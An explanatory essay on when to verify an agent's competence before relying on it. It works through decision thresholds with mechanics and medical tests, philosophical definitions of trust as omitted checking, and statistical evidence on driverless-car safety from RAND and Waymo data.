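# Trusting instead of checking: how agents decide whether to verify the competence of an agent they only partly understand

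## The choice between checking and relying

Anyone who depends on another's work can first check whether the other is competent, or can rely on them without checking. A motorist leaves her car with a mechanic she has never used. A publisher buys a translation from a language that nobody in the office reads. Neither can tell by looking whether the work is sound, but the motorist could pay a second garage to inspect the car, and the publisher could pay a second translator to compare the two texts. Whether checking is worthwhile depends on the same few quantities whether the work comes from a mechanic, a translator or an AI system.

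The *truster* is the party that must decide whether to rely on another party, check it first, or do without it. The *agent* is the party it might rely on, which can be a person, a firm, a machine or an AI system. A *check* is any act that takes time, money or other resources and reveals, perfectly or not, how good the agent or its work is. *Reliance* means acting on the assumption that the agent will perform. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* entry, following the philosopher Richard Holton, describes relying on something as planning on its happening, which a person can do while doubting that it will. Whether a truster who keeps checking still counts as *trusting* is a separate question, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* lists as open.

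An agent can let a truster down for want of *competence*, the ability to do the task well, or for want of *willingness*, when its aims or incentives do not lead it to do what the truster needs. Centeio Jorge, Tielman and Jonker (2022), in *Assessing Artificial Trust in Human-Agent Teams*, treat these as two separate beliefs that a truster forms, with reliance as the behaviour that results. (In their paper the truster is a piece of software and the agent a human teammate, so the vocabulary runs in both directions.)

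Car repair supplies examples of both incompetence and dishonesty. The Automobile Protection Association and the television programme W5 loosened the battery cable on two cars otherwise in perfect condition and took them to 19 randomly selected repair shops, complaining that the car sometimes would not start. CTV News reported that six shops found the cable and tightened it. Four could not find the fault but did no needless work, which looks like incompetence. Three recommended needless repairs, and six more carried them out and charged for them. Those nine shops look dishonest, but some of their mechanics may have sincerely misread the fault, and a customer at the counter cannot tell which.

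That customer's problem is *opacity*, which means that a truster cannot learn from an agent's internal workings how it will behave. Centeio Jorge and colleagues call the hidden features that make an agent trustworthy or not *krypta*, and the observable cues to them *manifesta*. When an agent is opaque, the truster has only the manifesta to go on, and sometimes they are enough. *Trusting Intelligent Machines*, by Andras, Esterle and colleagues, recounts that human experts at the board game Go could not explain some of the moves of AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, but could see that the moves won games.

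### One agent, one decision

The simplest version of the problem leaves willingness aside and happens only once. The agent is competent with probability *q*. If the truster relies on it, she gains *G* when it is competent and loses *L* when it is not. If she does without it, she gets 0: the motorist takes the bus. A check costs *k* and, to begin with, always gives the right answer. Her three options then have these expected values:

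- relying unchecked: *qG* − (1 − *q*)*L*
- checking first, and relying only if the agent turns out competent: *qG* − *k*
- doing without: 0

The loss *L* does not appear in the middle line because a truster who checks turns away every incompetent agent. She incurs *k* instead, whatever the check reveals. Checking is better than relying unchecked when *k* is below (1 − *q*)*L*, the expected loss that the check averts. It is better than doing without when *k* is below *qG*, the expected gain from relying only on a competent agent. Checking is the best of the three options when both conditions hold.

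Suppose a good repair is worth *G* = 100 to the motorist and a botched one costs her *L* = 400. If she can't check the mechanic, she should rely on him only if *q*, her probability that the repair will be good, exceeds *L*/(*G* + *L*), which is 0.80. If a check costs 20, checking is better than forgoing the repair when *q* is above 0.20, and better than relying unchecked when *q* is below 0.95, so she should check over most of the scale. At a cost of 60, the range narrows to between 0.60 and 0.85, and at 80 it disappears. In general, it disappears when the cost of checking reaches *GL*/(*G* + *L*). Above that cost, no truster with these stakes should check, whatever she believes about the mechanic.

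*On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* defines the *value of information* in the usual way, as the expected money a person who is indifferent to risk gains by learning how some uncertainty turns out before choosing. In the mechanic's case it is the smaller of *qG* and (1 − *q*)*L*. When *q* is 0.50, the motorist would otherwise have stayed away, so the information is worth the good repairs it lets her have, 50 on average. When *q* is 0.95, she would otherwise have gone ahead, so it is worth the botched repairs it spares her, 20 on average. Information that could not change what she does is worth nothing to her. The value peaks at *q* = 0.80, where she is indifferent between relying and doing without. Bickel, in *Relationship Between Perfect and Imperfect Information*, credits Mehrez and Stulman with a similar result from 1982. If the uncertain payoff of accepting shifts up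 or down without changing shape, perfect information is worth most when accepting and rejecting look equally good.

A doctor who suspects a disease has the same three choices. She can withhold treatment, test, or treat without testing. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), Pauker and Kassirer derived the two probabilities of disease that separate these choices. The doctor should withhold treatment below the "testing" threshold, test between the two thresholds, and treat without testing above the "test-treatment" threshold. In the motorist's example, 0.20 and 0.95 are the equivalent thresholds for the probability that the mechanic is competent.

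For the case where no test exists, *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives the dividing line as 1/(1 + *B*/*H*), where *B* is the net benefit of treating a sick patient and *H* the net harm of treating a healthy one. Replacing *B* with *G* and *H* with *L* gives *L*/(*G* + *L*), the 0.80 from before. The paper also reports that clinicians have not used the model widely, because its thresholds seemed implausibly far from the ones at which doctors act. The rule is therefore a guide to what a truster should do given her own stakes, but a poor predictor of what people do. One possible reason the paper offers is that the original model did not explicitly take account of how the person deciding weighs benefits against harms. In the example, a motorist who minds a loss twice as much as its money value should use 800 in place of 400, which raises her threshold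 for relying without any check from 0.80 to about 0.89.

An estimate of *q* can sometimes come from a record of how such agents perform. The economist Henry Schneider took a used Subaru to 40 garages after loosening the battery cable and draining some of the coolant. *Should you trust your auto repair garage?* (2012), a blog post, reports that 27 garages told him about the cable, 11 mentioned the coolant, and 10 recommended costly repairs that the car plainly did not need. A motorist who picks one of these garages at random should put *q* at about 0.68 for the cable and 0.28 for the coolant. With the invented stakes above and a check that costs 20, relying on the garage unchecked loses 60 on average for the cable job, while checking first gains 48. For the coolant job, relying loses 260 and checking gains 8. If the check costs 60, it is still just worthwhile for the cable, but she should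 not use the garage for the coolant. The same garage therefore has a different *q* for each task, which fits the view in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that trust usually relates a truster, an agent and a particular thing to do.

More often there is no such record, and trusters rely on evidence that is easier to get. Andras and colleagues point out that a person may trust a mechanic on a friend's recommendation, but only if the friend knows something about cars. A 2016 review of Anthony Pym and others' book *The Status of the Translation Profession in the European Union* describes how translators "signal" their skill and reliability to buyers who cannot judge the product. A recommendation or credential changes *q* before the truster has checked anything herself, and may change it enough to make checking pointless.

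*What Drives Fraud in a Credence Goods Market?* (Rasch and Waibel, 2015), a study of German garages, illustrates the rule when the doubt is about an agent's willingness to be honest rather than its competence. In its model, adapted from earlier theory, a customer who is told that her car needs a major repair should get a second opinion only if the time and trouble matter less to her than the expected saving. That saving is the price difference between the major and minor repairs, multiplied by the chance that her problem is really minor and the chance that the second garage is honest about it. Suppose half of all cars have a major fault, and garages recommend the major repair to half of the customers whose fault is minor. Then a third of the customers who are told "major" have a minor fault, and the second garage will admit it half the time. If the price difference is 300, the second opinion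 is worth only 50, partly because the second garage may cheat too.

### What opacity does to a check

Han, Perret and Powers (2020), in *When to (or not to) trust intelligent machines*, argue that people spend effort verifying ordinary dealings, such as by making sure a card payment was for the right amount, and that verifying takes more effort when the other side is a machine whose operation they cannot see. Their example is a sales chatbot that recommends one product over another. To remove the risk in trusting it, a customer would need to understand the program's source code, the specifications of the rival products, and the seller's dealings with the manufacturers. The designers may also have built the program to hide relevant facts from her. Opacity has the same effect as raising the price of a check from 20 to 60 in the motorist's example, which narrows the range in which checking is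 best from both ends.

Han and colleagues assume, however, that a truster who pays enough always learns the truth. This assumption is often too optimistic for an opaque agent, because the truster may pay in full and learn little. Suppose the check exposes only half of the incompetent mechanics and never rejects a competent one. The motorist who checks still gains 100 from every competent mechanic, but half of the incompetent ones pass and cost her 400 each. Checking first is therefore worth 100*q* − 200(1 − *q*) − *k*. If the check costs 20, it is better than doing without a mechanic only when *q* is above about 0.73, and better than relying unchecked only when *q* is below 0.90.

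| Price of the check | Incompetent agents it exposes | Checking is best when *q* lies between |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | all | 0.20 and 0.95 |
| 60 | all | 0.60 and 0.85 |
| 20 | half | 0.73 and 0.90 |
| 60 | half | never |

The lower end of the range has moved much further than the upper end, from 0.20 to 0.73, because a pass is no longer decisive. If a mechanic with *q* = 0.50 passes the weak check, the chance that he is competent rises to two in three, still short of the 0.80 at which the motorist should rely on anybody. She would have to turn him away whether he passed or failed, so the check cannot change what she does. For any *q* below two thirds, it would be worthless even if it were free.

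This is why lost accuracy cannot be treated as an addition to the price. The two have the same effect at the upper end of the range, where a half-blind check at 20 stops being worthwhile at the same *q* of 0.90 as a perfect check at 40. At the lower end, however, the perfect check is worthwhile from *q* = 0.40 and the half-blind one only from 0.73. A truster who accounted for opacity only by raising the price would therefore check doubtful agents she should leave alone.

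Han and colleagues expect people to check intelligent machines less often than they check each other, because machines are harder to check. The one-shot rule also predicts less checking in that case. A truster who has stopped checking then relies on the machine if her estimate of its competence is above 0.80, and refuses to use it if her estimate is below. Opacity can therefore lead people to avoid a machine as well as to rely on it unchecked.

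A test of skill also does not show whether an agent is willing to use that skill honestly, so an able mechanic who pads his bills will still pass. Rasch and Waibel found that more competent garages were less likely to overcharge, which would make skill a partial guide to honesty. But as they note, only six of the 124 garages overcharged, so the finding is weak evidence.

Many real checks give a score instead of a pass or fail, and the truster chooses the passing score. She should set it high for an agent she doubts and low for one she already has reason to think well of. Mungan, in *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making*, shows that the standard medical thresholds lead to too little testing because they are calculated as if a test's accuracy were fixed. The ranges in the table have the same defect wherever a truster can adjust the passing score.

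### What a single decision leaves out

Most trusters deal with the same agent more than once. If the agent's competence lasts, one check at the start can guide many later decisions. At *q* = 0.80, a perfect check is worth 80 to a motorist who needs one repair and up to 800 to one who already knows she will need ten. She might also skip the check and learn from the first repair, as long as she can tell if it was bad. If the agent's conduct can change from one occasion to the next, an early check is a weaker guide to later repairs, and a truster who checks every time at 20 per check gives up a fifth of what each good repair is worth to her. Repeated dealings may also give the agent a reason to behave well, but how strong a reason is uncertain. Rasch and Waibel note that Schneider found no evidence that reputation reduced needless or missed repairs at the garages he studied.

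The one-shot rule also treats *q* as fixed, whereas an agent that expects checks may act differently because of them. In Rasch and Waibel's model, garages overcharge less when second opinions are cheap, and customers have less reason to seek them when overcharging is rare, so each side's best choice depends on what the other does. The standard tool for such cases is the *equilibrium*, a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing only its own. In the model's equilibrium, garages overcharge some of the time and customers seek a second opinion some of the time.

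Finally, the truster can be wrong about *q*. Andras and colleagues warn that people tend to overestimate the intelligence of a machine whose workings they cannot see. They also describe people making the opposite mistake, often preferring a human forecaster to an algorithm even after watching the algorithm do better. Suppose the motorist puts *q* at 0.96 when it is really 0.70. She relies on the agent without checking and loses 50 on average, whereas a perfect check at 20 would have left her 50 ahead. If she puts *q* at 0.10 instead, she stays away and misses out on the same 50. With the perfect check, only a large error leads her to the wrong choice, because she will check at any estimate between 0.20 and 0.95. With the half-blind check, the range is only 0.73 to 0.90, so she needs a fairly accurate estimate of the agent's competence to tell whether checking makes sense.

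## The proposal that trusting means checking less

Several writers propose that trusting someone consists in leaving out checks one could have made, so that the more of these checks a person leaves out, the more she trusts. On this view, a motorist trusts her mechanic when she collects her car without paying a second garage to look it over. The proposal fits the way people ordinarily talk about trust, since parents who trust a babysitter do not ring home every half hour. Critics object to it as a definition, and their objections matter for studies that measure trust by how often people check, because a person may skip a check out of confidence, lack of money or laziness.

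### From saving thought to saving checks

In *Trust and Power*, the sociologist Niklas Luhmann argued that the world holds more possibilities than anyone can reason through, and that trust lets a person act as if some of them were ruled out. Perret, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling trust from cooperation*, summarise him as saying that people use trust as a rule of thumb to avoid calculating how likely every outcome of an interaction is. A motorist who trusts her mechanic does not consider whether he fitted a used part, invented the fault or forgot to tighten a bolt. Her trust mainly saves her thought, and because she doesn't consider these possibilities, she also doesn't visit a second garage to check.

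The philosopher Mariarosaria Taddeo argued that trust reduces supervision. Her 2010 account of *e-trust* deals largely with pieces of software that delegate tasks to one another. As Ferrario, Loi and Viganò (2019) describe it in *In AI We Trust Incrementally*, a program scores each possible partner on the outcomes of its past work, picks one on that score, and then neither does the task itself nor supervises the partner. Taddeo calls e-trust a second-order property, meaning that it describes the act of delegating, much as speed describes a journey. If two programs delegate the same task to the same partner, the one that supervises less delegates with more e-trust. Taddeo also requires a guarantee that the partner will perform unsupervised. Ferrario and colleagues find this implausible because they think a truster usually has only some degree of confidence, which is enough if relying on the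 partner is beneficial on balance.

Cristiano Castelfranchi and Rino Falcone, who build cognitive models of software agents, agree that trust in the strict sense is opposed to monitoring. But they see trust as a state of the truster's mind, made up of what she expects of the agent and how she rates it, and they see checking less as one effect of that state.

Ferrario and colleagues drop the requirement of a belief. In their terms, a truster has *simple trust* in an agent when she is willing to rely on it for a task and plans to do so without gathering or processing further information about whether it can do the task. A truster who investigated the agent last year can still have simple trust in it now, because the definition excludes only further checking. A small child can have simple trust in his mother, and a tourist can have it in a stranger whose hand gestures he follows to his hotel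 because he does not speak the language. *Reflective trust* is the belief that the agent is trustworthy, meaning that it has properties that are good reasons to rely on it without checking. Someone with both has *paradigmatic trust*, which is probably what most people mean by "trust". A person can also have reflective trust without simple trust. Ferrario and colleagues imagine two coworkers from countries that were once at war, each of whom concludes from past work that the other is trustworthy but still cannot shake off his suspicion.

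*Being Pragmatic About Reliance and Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Ferrario, 2025) follows a formal model by Loi and colleagues and extends Taddeo's property to every case of relying on anything. On this view, whoever relies also trusts to some degree. That degree falls as the truster puts more resources into monitoring, and it rises with the gain she expects, which grows with her confidence in the agent. Ferrario's example is a lung specialist who uses an AI system to look for COVID-19 in X-rays. He and his colleagues all follow the system when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong, but he also studies its documentation, interrupts other doctors on their rounds for second opinions, and has an engineer build him an interface to its technical details. His colleagues get the same results with much less effort, and on Ferrario's account, relying with more trust means relying more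 efficiently in this way.

The definitions give different results for a truster who makes no checks but expects the worst. She has simple trust but little trust in Castelfranchi and Falcone's sense. Her position on Ferrario's scale depends on the relative weights of her low confidence and her lack of monitoring.

### What an observer gains

Perret and colleagues give the main argument for defining trust by behaviour, which is that an observer can count a truster's checks without knowing what she believes or feels. This is most useful when an observer cannot observe the truster's mental state, as with people and agents built on large language models.

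Counting checks also separates trust from cooperation. Economists often study trust with a game in which one player decides whether to rely on another, who can then honour or abuse that trust. They treat the decision to rely on the other player as trust. Perret and colleagues object that this confuses an outcome, cooperation, with one of its causes. Two wholesalers might both have paid the same supplier promptly for years, though one opens every crate on arrival and the other opens one in twenty. They cooperate equally well, and the only sign that the second trusts the supplier more is that it opens fewer crates.

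Defining trust as checking less applies to machines without crediting them with motives. It also makes trust more than reliance, since a person can rely on something and still check it constantly. The definition would therefore avoid a difficulty that Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues describe in *Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI* (2023). If trust is purely a matter of evidence and belief, a trustworthy AI system is hard to distinguish from a merely reliable one, but if trust requires goodwill in the trusted party, "trustworthy AI" looks like a category mistake. Hatherley argued in 2020 that medical AI cannot be a proper object of trust because it lacks the motives that matter between people. In their reply, *Trust does not need to be human* (2020), Ferrario, Loi and Viganò refused to assume that trust only describes relations between humans.

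### Trust or calculated risk

The sociologist James Coleman defined trust in 1990 without mentioning checks. As James (2001) states his rule in *On the Reliability of Trusting*, a person trusts when the expected gain from doing so exceeds the expected loss. The motorist used the same rule to choose between an unchecked repair and the bus, but *q* is now the probability that the other party is trustworthy. The economist Oliver Williamson concluded that the word "trust" is unnecessary in commerce, where "calculated risk" describes what people are doing, and he kept it for close personal ties.

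His objection has force against the reduced-checking view, because the motorist's decision to skip a check can be explained without calling it trust. If she puts *q* at 0.96, a perfect check would save her 16 on average, so she doesn't buy one at a price of 20.

James has a different complaint about Coleman's rule, which is that a person who declines to trust simply walks away. An employer who doubts a worker can instead hire him and watch him. James therefore says that she trusts the worker if she gives him a task and lets him get on with it unmonitored. In his model the worker does either the agreed amount of work, *a*\*, or some smaller amount, *a*. The effort costs him *V*(*a*\*) or *V*(*a*), and breaking his word costs him *H* for every unit he leaves undone, where a more honest worker has a higher *H*. Unwatched, he keeps his word only if *H* is at least

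[*V*(*a*\*) − *V*(*a*)] / (*a*\* − *a*),

which is the effort he would save per unit left undone. Suppose instead that the employer monitors him, catches shirking with probability *p*, and then withholds his wage *w*. The honesty he needs falls by *pw*/(*a*\* − *a*). If a shirker saves effort worth 50 by leaving ten units undone, an unwatched worker needs an *H* of 5. With a wage of 100 and a one-in-five chance of detection, a watched worker needs only 3.

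An employer who doesn't monitor is therefore relying on more honesty from the worker than one who does. James concludes that two employers with the same monitoring costs may act differently because they judge the worker's character, or the temptation he faces, differently. Williamson could answer that character is another input to the calculation. A better reply comes from Luhmann's side, and Perret and colleagues build it into their model. A truster with limited time and attention follows a rule of thumb instead of calculating afresh at each dealing. The calculation may explain why the rule benefits the truster, even though the truster doesn't think about it.

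### Goodwill and settled minds

For the philosopher Annette Baier, trusting someone means relying on their good will. Nguyen, in *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, illustrates her distinction between trust and mere reliance with a person who walks past his office every day at five minutes to noon. If he uses this as his signal to go and teach, he is relying on the passer-by, but he has no grounds for complaint if the person fails to appear one day. If the person had promised to knock and then forgot, he would feel betrayed, and Baier takes the possibility of betrayal as the sign of trust. Nobody checks anything in either case, so the amount of checking does not distinguish trust from mere reliance.

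Defining trust by goodwill has its own problems. Nguyen cites Onora O'Neill's observation that a patient may trust a doctor for her professionalism without expecting any goodwill from her. Baier also accepts that people who trust check less. Ferrario quotes a later essay in which Baier writes that trust involves "economizing on monitoring, supervision, and audits". Her distinction rules out only the converse, that anyone who checks less must be trusting.

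Nguyen's own account also starts from the absence of checking, but he defines trust by the truster's attitude. To trust something to perform is to have an attitude of not questioning that it will. This attitude consists of a disposition to accept immediately that the thing will perform, and a further disposition to deflect questions about that acceptance. Strong enough evidence can still make the truster question it. People can have this attitude towards a climbing rope or the ground, and Nguyen presents it as one form of trust alongside those that depend on goodwill or commitment. He describes losing this attitude towards other drivers after one swerved across a country road and hit him head-on. He relied on them as much as before and thought no worse of their goodwill, but he couldn't help being suspicious of them.

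Arnon Keren's account, which explains trust through *preemptive reasons*, has a similar consequence. A preemptive reason is a reason to set certain considerations aside instead of weighing them, like the reason an order gives a soldier. On this view, a truster has a preemptive reason against taking precautions. A motorist might work out before every repair whether a second opinion is worth the money and decide each time that it is too expensive. If trust were measured only by how rarely she checks, she would trust her mechanic completely. On Nguyen's and Keren's accounts, she does not trust him at all, because she reconsiders whether to check before every repair. Williamson would say that she has taken a calculated risk.

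### Three customers of one garage

Three customers bring out further disagreements. An idle customer used to get second opinions and has stopped because she can't be bothered, as she would have with any garage. A poor customer would like a second opinion on every repair and cannot afford one. A taxi driver thinks the garage excellent, but the law in her city requires an independent inspection after each repair. Applied to them, the accounts give these verdicts:

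| Account | Idle customer | Poor customer | Taxi driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare count of omitted checks | trusts | trusts | does not trust |
| Simple trust, in Ferrario and colleagues | trusts | trusts | does not, though she believes the garage trustworthy |
| Trust as a property of reliance, in Ferrario | more than if she checked | more than if she checked | can trust highly, through confidence |
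| Coleman's expected gain | if her odds are good enough | if her odds are good enough | yes, given her high opinion |
| Baier's goodwill | only if she counts on the garage's goodwill | only if she counts on the garage's goodwill | only if she counts on the garage's goodwill |
| Unquestioning attitude, in Nguyen | only if she would resist doubts | not while she worries | if the inspection is a formality to her |

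The idle customer is the clearest counterexample to defining trust only by how much less an agent checks. Defenders can answer by counting only the skipped checks that result from the other agent's record, as Perret and colleagues do. The trusting strategies in their model check a partner every time until its good turns outnumber its bad ones by a set margin, and only then check less often. This definition excludes an agent that always cooperates and never checks. It also excludes the idle customer, because the garage's record played no part in her decision to stop checking.

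This repair makes the observer's job harder, because she now has to know why the checks stopped. An experimenter could find out by giving the same truster two agents with different records. A truster that is only idle would neglect both equally, while one that trusts would check the agent with the better record less. If the truster is software, the experimenter can also run a copy that has no memory of the record and see whether it checks more.

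The repair also excludes trust that isn't based on a record. Nguyen's toddler eats whatever his father hands him, and Baier held that any adequate account must cover children's trust in the people who look after them. Simple trust covers the toddler, but it again counts the idle customer as trusting. Nguyen can separate the two using *non-trust*, a state he takes from the philosopher Katherine Hawley. A hiker on an ordinary path may walk for a while without thinking about her footing, but she doesn't tend to resist the thought when the path gets rough. The idle customer may be like that hiker, and her reaction to the first rumour about the garage would show whether she is.

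The poor customer skips the check because of its price. Suppose she puts *q* at 0.85 and a second opinion would cost her 80, counting what she would have to go without. It would save her only 60 on average, so she skips it. A better-off customer who puts *q* at 0.96 skips a check that costs 20 because it would save her only 16 on average. If the check cost each of them 30, the poor customer would buy it and the better-off one still would not. Skipped checks are therefore a fair guide to confidence only among trusters who face the same price and have the same stakes. A customer with only 100 to lose would also save 16 on average from a check if she put *q* at 0.84.

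Ferrario and colleagues accept that the poor customer has a kind of trust. They list lack of time and language barriers among the reasons people don't check, and they treat the burden of checking as itself a reason to trust. Their example is the user of an AI product who would have to study computer science and applied mathematics to assess it. If she relies on the product without believing it trustworthy, they call her trust "deviant". Nguyen would not call it trust. He quotes a manual that warns trail runners not to trust wooden bridges or the churned-up ground beside them, and notes that a runner sometimes has to step there anyway. A runner who does so relies on the ground but watches it closely.

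Many users of AI systems are in the same position as the poor customer because the systems are opaque and hard to check. If every omitted check counted as trust, a developer could increase the public's trust in a system by making it harder to inspect, even if nobody came to think better of it. This is a strong reason to measure trust in a way that doesn't depend on how difficult or expensive checking is, however one defines the word "trust".

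Ferrario discusses a case similar to the taxi driver's. Hospital policy requires a lung specialist to carry out a series of checks and record the reasons for his treatment decisions, however well he comes to know the AI system. Ferrario argues that the specialist's trust can still grow because his confidence can. This seems right, but confidence is a mental state, so the account loses some of the observability that made reduced checking attractive. Ferrario concedes that the model needs a fuller account of how such confidence forms and still lacks systematic empirical tests.

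A defender who still wants to define trust by behaviour can count only the checks that the truster is free to omit. A taxi driver who has only the legally required inspection done omits every optional check. This approach fails where the rules already demand every check worth making, because trusting and suspicious agents then behave alike. Whether the taxi driver has simple trust is also less clear than the table suggests. Ferrario and colleagues introduce simple trust, roughly, as a willingness to rely without checking, which she has. But their full definition also requires a plan to go without further information, which the law does not let her make.

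### Checks that build trust

Castelfranchi and Falcone contrast strict trust with monitoring, but they also argue that checks can build trust. With safeguards in place, a truster can decide to rely on an agent even when her confidence in the agent alone would not be enough, and an agent that knows it is being watched may take more care.

However, a record built up under observation can mislead when the doubt is about willingness. In the example based on James's model, a worker with an *H* of 4 does the full job while his employer monitors him, because he then needs an *H* of only 3. Encouraged by his record, she stops monitoring him. He now needs an *H* of 5, so he shirks. She would have learned how he behaves when he thinks nobody is looking if she had monitored him without his knowledge.

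Competence is less sensitive to being watched. Nguyen describes a method for training climbers who have good evidence that their rope will hold but still cannot stop thinking about it. They repeatedly climb a little above their last anchor point and jump off until they are bored, then do the same from higher up. Testing the rope does not make it hold better, so each fall is sound evidence about the next. Ferrario similarly says that the specialist's research into his AI system lowers his trust while he is doing it but may justify fewer checks later. Heavy checking early on can therefore be how someone comes to trust, which an observer who counts checks over a single week would miss.

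Checks also differ in whether they question an agent's general reliability or its performance on a given occasion. Nguyen imagines a researcher who spends her career studying the failings of human memory, including her own, but still acts without hesitation on her memory of when her doctor's appointment is. On his account, she trusts her memory because she does not question what she remembers on a given occasion. By the same reasoning, a motorist could read a yearly audit of her garage and still trust the garage with each repair, but getting a second opinion on every bill would show that she did not trust it.

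Ferrario and colleagues point out, however, that developers retrain many AI systems on new data, so the same customer may get different results on different days. They suggest that a program that learns cannot be as trustworthy as one that does not, unless its learning is sufficiently controlled. Someone who thoroughly checked last month's version therefore has less reason to skip checking this month's than a climber has to stop testing her rope.

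## Proving a driverless car safe by driving it

A motorist can get a quote from a second garage for checking her mechanic's work, but a regulator has no equivalent expert to ask whether a driverless car is safe. If she can't understand the car's software, she can only watch the car drive and count how often it fails. The rarer the failures, the farther the car has to drive, and for fatal crashes the distance is hundreds of millions of miles.

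### Why the price is about 3/*f*

Let *f* be the agent's *failure rate*, the probability that it fails on one use, and suppose that no use affects any other. The agent then gets through *n* uses without a failure with probability (1 − *f*)ⁿ. A truster who wants to be 95% confident that the failure rate is below *f* needs a run of successes so long that an agent failing at rate *f* or worse would manage it at most 5% of the time:

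(1 − *f*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *f*). The numerator is nearly −3, and for small *f* the denominator is close to −*f*, so *n* is about 3/*f*. To show that an agent fails less than once in 1,000 uses, the truster needs 2,995 uses without a failure, or roughly 3,000. To show that it fails less than once in 10,000, she needs ten times as many.

The 95% means that, among agents that fail once in 1,000 uses, one in twenty would pass the test by luck. The chance that a particular agent passed by luck also depends on what the truster had reason to believe about it before the test.

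The test can continue after a failure, but it takes longer. The truster needs about 4.7/*f* uses in all with one failure and about 6.3/*f* with two, so the 3,000 trials become roughly 4,700 and 6,300.

The failure-free test also turns away most agents that are only somewhat better than they need to be. An agent that fails half as often as the standard allows has only a 22% chance of passing, and an agent would need to be about 13 times better than the standard to have an 80% chance. The perfect check on the mechanic, by contrast, never turned away a competent one.

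If each trial costs the truster 1, the check costs *k* = 3/*f*. Under the one-shot decision rule, she should run it only if it averts an expected loss larger than *k*, which usually requires one test to cover a great many later uses.

### RAND's 275 million miles

Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety* (2016), written for the RAND Corporation, a research institute, applied this kind of reasoning to driverless cars. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) gives the best-known result. Americans die at a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles driven, and a driverless car would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars, larger than any that RAND knew of, would need more than 12 years to cover that distance, driving day and night at an average of about 25 miles an hour.

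The regulator would need far more driving to estimate the death rate to within 20% either way. The relative random error in a count is inversely proportional to the count's square root, so she would have to observe about 96 deaths. A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would cover 8.8 billion miles in the process, which would take the same 100 cars 400 years. Kalra and Paddock put the requirement at hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, and concluded that test driving alone could not establish safety before cars went on sale.

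Americans together drive 275 million miles in about 45 minutes. This is based on their total for 2022, about 3.2 trillion miles, a figure cited by Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company. The difficulty in 2016 was that somebody had to drive those 275 million miles before the public could use driverless cars.

### What driverless fleets have logged since

By the end of June 2026 Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver, almost exactly the distance in RAND's example. It reached that total by running a taxi service, so most of the evidence came after the public had begun to rely on the cars. Other road users bore part of the risk of this testing.

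The record does not pass RAND's test, because it includes at least one death. *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*, a news report, describes a crash in September 2025 in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell into the road and was hit by another car. Waymo's comparisons count crashes regardless of fault, for both its own cars and human drivers, so a fair test has to count this one, even though few people would blame the Waymo car. One death raises the required distance from 275 million miles to 435 million.

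Fewer miles are needed when the comparison uses local figures. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) counted 4,895 human drivers involved in fatal crashes over 222 billion non-motorway miles in the urban areas where Waymo operated. That is about 2.2 per 100 million miles, twice RAND's figure, partly because one death can involve several vehicles. To demonstrate a lower rate than this, a fleet with one fatal crash would need about 215 million miles, and a fleet with two would need 286 million. Waymo's total falls between them, so a single additional crash could change the result. The calculation is rough because Waymo's mix of cities has changed, but it is consistent with Waymo's statement that it has not driven enough for a statistically significant comparison of fatal crashes.

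Regulators can get an answer sooner by counting something more common than deaths. The table applies the 3/*f* rule to several outcomes. Waymo adjusted the last three human rates to match the areas where its cars drive.

| Outcome | Human rate per million miles | Failure-free miles needed | Waymo's rate per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death, all US roads (RAND) | 0.011 | 275 million | not published |
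| Fatal crash, city roads without motorways (Teoh and colleagues) | 0.022 | 136 million | not published |
| Serious injury or death (Waymo) | 0.21 | 14 million | 0.01 |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle (Waymo) | 1.61 | 1.9 million | 0.29 |
| Any reported injury (Waymo) | 3.77 | 0.8 million | 0.67 |

Waymo's cars were in about three crashes with a serious injury or death, where human drivers covering the same distance would have been in about 58. Three crashes in 271 million miles put the true rate, with 95% confidence, below 0.03 per million, a seventh of the human rate, so chance cannot explain the gap. A regulator who concludes that the cars also kill fewer people has to assume that deaths fall roughly in proportion to serious injuries. That is plausible, but three crashes are too few to rule out that the cars crash rarely but very badly, in which case deaths would fall by less than serious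 injuries.

Waymo publishes these figures about itself, so it matters whether others get similar ones. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), a peer-reviewed study by the company's researchers Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, covered 56.7 million miles. According to eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out*, it found 85% fewer suspected serious injuries than with human drivers and 96% fewer crashes at intersections. Insurance claims are another measure, and they do not depend on anyone calling the police. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that over 25.3 million miles Waymo's cars drew 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers. Compared with drivers of recent cars with modern safety aids, the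 reductions were 86% and 90%. The insurer Swiss Re led the claims analysis in collaboration with Waymo.

Teoh and colleagues, who did their study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, are the most independent of the three groups, although no journal has yet peer-reviewed their paper. In the years they studied, 2021 to 2024, companies had to report even trivial contact between a driverless car and something else, while human drivers left many crashes unreported. To make the two comparable, the researchers read accounts of 736 crashes and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. Waymo cars with no driver had 64 such crashes over about 50 million miles. Their crash rate was 68% lower than that of human drivers, with a 95% confidence interval of 60% to 75%, and their rate of crashes with injuries was 81% lower.

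The injury figure makes the cars look slightly safer than they are, because nearly half of the Waymo cars in those crashes had nobody inside to hurt. The human average also includes drunk and distracted drivers, so a car can beat it and still drive worse than a sober, attentive person. But reading crash reports, counting insurance claims and adjusting police statistics have different weaknesses, and the cars do much better than human drivers by all three methods. A regulator therefore has good grounds to believe that these cars crash less than human drivers on the streets where they operate.

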